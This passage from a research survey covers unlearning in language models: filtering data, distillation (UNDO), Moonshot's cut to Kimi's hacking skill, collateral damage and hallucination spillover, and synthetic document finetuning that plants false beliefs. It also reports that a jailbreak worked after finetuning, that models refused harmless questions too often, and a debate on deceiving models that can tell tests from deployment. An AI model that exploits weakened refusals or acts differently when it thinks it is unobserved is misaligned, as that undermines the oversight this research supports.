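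Filtering tokens preserved more of the models' biology ability than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. This advantage grew with model size, across models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

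Rathi and Radford also finetuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so they don't establish how large that advantage generally is.

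Models trained on filtered data sometimes answered medical questions with fluent falsehoods, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Nobody had planned these answers, so a developer can't rely on them to be harmless, as they could with a false account chosen in advance. But the model with token removal was easy to train to refuse medical questions. After this training, it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions, while the model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

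### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering requires someone to label an entire pretraining collection. Lee and colleagues avoid this by unlearning first, with a small labelled forget set, and then training a new model on the outputs of the unlearned one. In this process, known as distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. With p(v) for the teacher's probability of the next token v and q(v) for the student's, training minimizes

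D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)),

which is zero when the two agree exactly. If the student starts from random weights, it has no memory of the forgotten material and can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal.

In one experiment, the goal was to remove Korean from a model with 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean. Ordinary unlearning suppressed the language, but finetuning on Korean text quickly restored it. A student distilled from the unlearned model relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on it. Starting the student from new weights matters, because models trained to imitate an oracle while keeping their old weights relearned quickly.

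Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO, and it sets the student's starting weights to

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, α controls how much of the old model disappears and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 · 0.50 + 0.06 · 0.20, or about 0.21. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the data.

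The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B slower to relearn the hazardous material but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88 points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015 percent of the original pretraining data.

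Distillation might also suit belief-level unlearning, though the tested teachers only suppressed or scrambled the forgotten material. A teacher that gives 1949 as the WHO's founding year would pass that answer to a student that had never learned 1948. But the student copies all of the teacher's probabilities, including those of unlikely answers. If the teacher still ranks 1948 second, the student will learn that too, so the developer would have to make sure that the false account had replaced the truth even among the teacher's less likely answers.

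### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied a late form of filtering to a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by further training its earlier model K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

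Moonshot tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the data left in solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model 81 percent, and K3 33.3 percent. Removing the data therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

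The small effect is consistent with what O'Brien and colleagues suggest, that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Writing an exploit takes some specialized knowledge, but also skill at reading code, spotting errors and testing ideas, which ordinary programming data teaches. Moonshot could not have removed that data without giving up much of what its customers use the model for.

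## What each approach costs in accuracy, safety and trust

To remove more hacking skill from its model, Moonshot would have had to give up programming skill that its customers want. Unlearning content from a finished model involves a similar trade-off, because the training also changes weights that other knowledge depends on. Weight-level methods mostly damage the model's fluency and its knowledge of subjects close to the forgotten one. Training on false answers can also make a model less truthful about unrelated subjects, and some researchers object to the practice even when it works.

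### Damage near the forgotten subject

Training a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" can weaken both the link between France and Paris and what the model has learned about the word "capital". *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning the sentence about France also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as strongly.

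According to *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), unlearning with NPO substantially lowered the probability of words from TOFU's forget set, even in ordinary Wikipedia text. When the researchers turned 84 of the forgotten questions into multiple-choice questions, the correct answer often became the least likely option. An attacker could therefore recover some answers by picking the least likely option.

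General exams can miss this kind of damage. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) puts a hazardous WMDP question before each harmless MMLU question and scores only the answer to the harmless one. The table shows accuracy in percent; random guessing gives 25.

| Method | Zephyr-7B, MMLU alone | Zephyr-7B, after a WMDP question | Qwen3-8B, MMLU alone | Qwen3-8B, after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
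| Original model | 58.1 | 55.9 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.0 | 25.6 | 36.2 | 26.2 |
| Gradient difference | 50.8 | 27.1 | 53.1 | 34.3 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 29.5 | 57.3 | 44.5 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 57.5 | 24.5 | 58.6 | 46.9 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 42.2 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On Zephyr, RMU lowered accuracy on the plain exam by less than two points, but the model scored barely above guessing when a hazardous question came first. Milder wording can also cause failures, which may matter more to a developer, since few honest users ask about weapons first. The RMU model correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green, but it answered "This is a saaaa" after a preface about a safety review that used words such as "biosecurity". In a larger test with short cues related to hazardous biology, RMU lowered accuracy from 53.1 to 50.2 percent on Zephyr and from 64.1 to 43.8 percent on Qwen3-8B.

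RMU moves the activations for forbidden text to an arbitrary point. RA², the method of Ling and colleagues, moves them towards nearby activations from the retain set, which the later layers can still process. When the researchers reversed the direction of this movement, the model forgot hazardous biology about as well and kept its MMLU score, but its accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 43 to 24 percent. Some of the damage therefore depends on where a method moves the activations, not on how much the model forgets. Zephyr still lost almost 14 points on this test with RA².

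The damage unlearning does to other knowledge also depends on how the original model stores what it knows. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia. For part of the training, which varied in length between models, they let biology articles update only a small group of weights. The longer this restriction lasted, the more the models' representations of biology differed from those of other subjects. They then unlearned biology with three methods and compared the models at the same level of forgetting. RMU and a form of gradient ascent damaged performance on retained text about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated models. With the third method, the damage was only about 1.3 times as large. All this damage was greater for medicine, chemistry and other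 subjects close to biology than for distant ones, partly because the retain set contained no text about the close subjects.

### Gibberish, invention and repeated requests

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, give a reason why methods that make the original answer unlikely can make a model produce gibberish. They compared two answers to a question about a fictitious author's book. A model retrained without data about the author invented a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", while a model that had collapsed during unlearning repeated the word "keen". The original model gave the invented title a log-likelihood score of −0.998 and the repeated word −1.50. An objective that rewards unlikely text therefore favours the repeated word, even though a model that had never seen the data would invent a title.

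On TOFU, the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers about retained authors and the correct answers was 0.917 after retraining, 0.601 after gradient difference, 0.318 after NPO and 0.001 after gradient ascent. With Qwen3-8B, NPO did better than gradient difference, 0.637 to 0.347. How much a method damages retained knowledge evidently depends on the model and the settings as well as on the loss function. Xu and colleagues point out that rankings also depend on how a benchmark combines its scores. In one matched comparison on TOFU, RMU suppressed memorized text more than SimNPO did, but ranked lower once the score included general ability and privacy.

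Weight-level methods can also make a model hallucinate, which means stating made-up content as fact. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports ratings of a Llama model with one billion weights before and after NPO, on scales where higher is better. The rating for avoiding hallucination fell from 8.96 to 4.53 and relevance fell from 7.65 to 5.63, but fluency fell only from 8.67 to 8.34.

The damage grows when deletion requests arrive one after another. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model unlearned five parts of TOFU in sequence, using NPO with a retain term. The model lost more general ability than models that each unlearned a single part, and the losses grew more severe as the sequence continued. Each round also weakens the model's memory of material that later requests will cover, so the same amount of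 training is then more than those requests need.

### Counterfactual tuning and the knowledge it should keep

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared seven methods on RWKU, a benchmark that asks models to forget 200 real public figures. Their extended version, RWKU+, adds measures of side effects. One of them is the retain cost,

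C_r = Δ_r / Δ_f,

where Δ_f is the drop in accuracy on the forget set and Δ_r the drop on the retain set. A cost of 0.5 means that the model lost one point of retained knowledge for every two points it forgot.

Three of the methods train the model on false information. Plain counterfactual tuning finetunes it on false passages about the person. The other two use preference training. One trains the model to prefer false passages, and the other, AltPO, trains it to prefer false answers to questions. The table also includes scores on HaluEval, a general test of hallucination, where a higher score means fewer hallucinations.

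| Method | Llama-3-8B, forgotten | Llama-3-8B, retained | Llama-3-8B, retain cost | Llama-3-8B, HaluEval | Mistral-7B, retain cost | Mistral-7B, HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | 0.708 | – | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.657 | 0.45 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.662 | 0.51 | 0.795 |
| Finetuning on refusals | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.851 | 0.50 | 0.764 |
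| Preference training, refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.918 | 0.58 | 0.715 |
| Finetuning on false passages | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.382 | 1.60 | 0.706 |
| Preference training, false passages | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.449 | 0.91 | 0.335 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.454 | 0.71 | 0.566 |

Plain counterfactual tuning destroyed more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep than of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. AltPO did much better. On Llama, it removed more of the target knowledge than any other method, and its ratio of unintended to intended knowledge loss was only slightly higher than that of preference training towards refusals. This ratio makes the methods easy to compare but can mislead, because they reached different levels of forgetting, and the last few points of forgetting may damage more of the other knowledge than the first few.

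Ye and colleagues suspect that contradictions among the false passages cause much of the damage. If a language model writes each passage separately, it may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing in one and Tokyo in another. Less obviously, changing his father in one passage and his grandfather in another can produce an impossible family tree.

To measure this, the researchers computed the weight change that training on each passage would produce and compared the changes in pairs. The changes went in opposing directions for fewer than 10 percent of the pairs of true passages, but for nearly half of the pairs of false ones. The researchers then wrote a consistent false profile for each person, generated 500 passages from it and discarded any that did not match it. After that, almost no pairs conflicted.

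Making the false passages consistent improved forgetting but did not reduce the damage to other knowledge. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 0.488 with the original passages and to 0.376 with the consistent ones. Accuracy on the retain set was almost the same, at 0.572 and 0.566, far below the untouched model's 0.921 in the earlier comparison. Relative to that model, the retain accuracy lost per point of forget accuracy lost dropped from about 0.80 to 0.65, entirely because the model forgot more. Contradictions among the original passages therefore can't explain most of the lost knowledge.

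### Hallucination on unrelated questions

Gradient ascent and NPO lowered the HaluEval score by about five points or less. All three methods that train on false accounts also lowered it, in most cases by 25 points or more. Ye and colleagues call this hallucination spillover and argue that repeated training on false answers teaches a model to make things up more generally, much as training on refusals can make a model refuse harmless questions.

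General damage could explain part of the drop, since a model that has lost facts will give more wrong answers, but the results on Mistral suggest that training on falsehoods also contributed. Gradient ascent and plain counterfactual tuning damaged retained knowledge there about equally, by 24.1 and 23.5 points, but the HaluEval score fell by 4.7 points under gradient ascent and by 11.3 under counterfactual tuning.

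HaluEval is an imperfect measure of that effect. Training Llama to refuse raised its score by up to 21 points, which the researchers attribute to the test giving higher scores to models that refuse too much. They didn't report HaluEval results for the consistent passages, so a coherent false account might cause less spillover. There was a related blurring of true and false in the probing experiment on Llama models, but training on mathematics problems had a similar effect.

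### What SDF did to capabilities and refusals

Wang and colleagues found much smaller side effects from SDF. They took the Claude 3.5 Haiku models that had learned false information about hazardous topics and tested them in areas including general knowledge, science, mathematics, truthfulness, bias and following instructions. The models' capabilities were roughly unchanged. Two of these models had learned false chemistry, about a poison and an illegal drug, and their scores on MMLU's college chemistry questions did not fall.

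The score on HarmBench, a test of whether a model withstands harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues describe the models as slightly more harmful, but the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 grew from 0.04 to 0.10, making it 2.5 times as large. The automated jailbreak that failed on the original Haiku but worked on the finetuned models also suggests that they are less resistant to harmful requests. The developer has planted falsehoods about only a few of the many subjects HarmBench covers, so a model that complies with a harmful request on any other subject gives out true information. The falsehoods may not have caused the drop, since even harmless finetuning can weaken refusals.

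GPT-4o-mini had large drops in capability, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's finetuning service. The service allowed training only on an assistant's replies, so they had to present each document as a reply to a short tag. This implanted the false beliefs more strongly but reduced capability more.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The results for SDF and counterfactual tuning don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different models, training and tests. Wang and colleagues mainly used Haiku and a Llama model with 70 billion weights, while Ye and colleagues used models with seven and eight billion. How intensely the models were trained may matter more. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, SDF training usually made one pass through the documents at a learning rate of 0.00001. The experiment with consistent false passages made five passes at 0.0002, so each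 step was roughly 20 times as large, and a gentler run might have preserved more.

The tests also measured different kinds of damage. Wang and colleagues didn't use HaluEval or a set of retained facts like RWKU's. Their unchanged exam scores are weak evidence that such facts survived, because a model can pass a broad exam after losing many particular facts. In the experiment that mixed consistent and contradictory passages, all the models scored between 0.62 and 0.63 on MMLU but answered only 56 to 63 percent of the retained questions correctly.

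Counterfactual training does not always do much damage to other knowledge. CiPO, which includes a retain loss, made a model forget many private details and barely affected the ones it was meant to keep. The later version of SDF uses ordinary web text for similar protection. Testing that version on RWKU+ and HaluEval would show whether the spillover comes from the falsehoods themselves or from harsh training without enough protection.

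### When an honest user gets the false version

Someone who plants a false recipe to mislead an attacker cannot be sure that only attackers will see it. Haiku still refused direct requests for dangerous instructions, so an honest user who asks for them would usually get a refusal. But a nurse who asks about a poison's symptoms may get an answer that draws on the false account. The college chemistry scores don't rule this out, because a model could pass the exam while holding false beliefs about a single compound.

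Ye and colleagues warn that models trained on counterfactuals could mislead users if developers deploy them without careful checks, and that someone could use the same technique to suppress true public information. They also consider fabrication harder to repair than excessive refusal. Extra training on unrelated questions can partly correct a model that refuses too often, while even small gains in truthfulness usually take a great deal of training.

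Errors from weight-level methods are sometimes easier to notice. Readers can tell that "This is a saaaa" is an error, whereas a confident false answer looks like a correct one. But NPO can also leave a model that gives fluent, wrong answers.

### The dispute over teaching models falsehoods

After the SDF report appeared in April 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that it is generally a bad idea to mislead language models deliberately. He said the practice is brittle, makes models more paranoid and distressed, and sets up an adversarial relationship between models and developers. Sam Marks, who co-wrote the report, defended the research in a public exchange with him.

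On brittleness, Kulveit compared the models to party members in Soviet Russia, who learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them when appropriate without necessarily believing them. A model might likewise learn when to repeat a falsehood while still detecting, at some deeper level, that the documents sound synthetic. Marks replied that SDF trains on text that resembles web pages, and the chatbot then asserts the claims without having practised them. He added that models still gave the implanted answer when told about the technique and asked for the truth. In the report's own test, such a warning only slightly lowered belief on the strictest measure.

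Both agreed that experiments would have to settle the disagreement. Kulveit thought developers had already run some by accident when they trained models to say that they have no goals or self-awareness, since people can sometimes lead those models to doubt it. He expected such beliefs to become less stable as models get better at examining their own thinking. Later results on belief depth partly support each side, since moderately plausible claims mostly held up under scrutiny and highly implausible ones often didn't.

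Marks largely accepted the other two objections for widely deployed models, but thought that telling the model about the false information would remove most of the harm. He imagined a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course will contain some false information to foil any student who wants to build a weapon. He suggested that most people would not feel seriously wronged by this or stop trusting the professor about everything else.

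Marks also distinguished research from deployment. Deployed models run in far more copies, so if models have preferences that matter, deceiving deployed models violates more of those preferences. Developers may also need deployed models to believe them, for example when offering a model a deal in return for revealing that it is misaligned. Kulveit doubted that developers could maintain this distinction. Some experiments work only if the model thinks it is in ordinary use. If developers tell only deployed models about training on false information, a model can use the disclosure to work out which situation it is in. If a model can't tell whether it is deployed, its distrust may carry over from the laboratory to deployment. Marks conceded that he was quite uncertain on this point, and that laboratories already tell models many false things during tests.

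Kulveit's deeper objection rested on a duty not to lie, the virtue of honesty and the value of being able to make agreements that the other side trusts, so it didn't depend on models having preferences. He argued that finetuning data is one of the closest things a model has to a trusted source, because developers choose it deliberately, whereas pretraining data will always contain lies and propaganda. He thought disclosure wouldn't repair the damage, because the model would learn that its developers use even finetuning to deceive it. The model might then distrust everything, or reason in unstable ways about which signals are lies. Kulveit noted that AI models had written most of the argument about finetuning and disclosure.

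Marks asked whether Kulveit would object equally to mixing the same documents into pretraining, or to methods that edit facts directly in the weights. He also proposed a narrower disclosure, telling the model that its training included fictional virology textbooks but no other deliberately misleading data. This is probably the best answer to the worry about general distrust, because it confines the deception to one subject. But it works only if the model believes that the rest of its training data isn't deliberately misleading, and Kulveit worries that it would have less reason to believe this.

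Wang and colleagues advise caution in using SDF outside research. They note that current models often express discomfort about learning false information, and that nobody knows whether such preferences deserve moral weight. They also worry that models which expect people to alter their beliefs may stop trusting honest statements. They recommend that developers who use SDF on a widely deployed model tell the model they have done so, though not necessarily which facts are false, and announce the decision publicly.

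An announcement would give honest users a reason to check the model's answers, but it would also warn attackers not to trust a recipe they extract. The exception for research doesn't help much with unlearning either, because false knowledge about weapons protects the public only in models that the public can use. Marks accepted Kulveit's concerns about trust and distress for those models.
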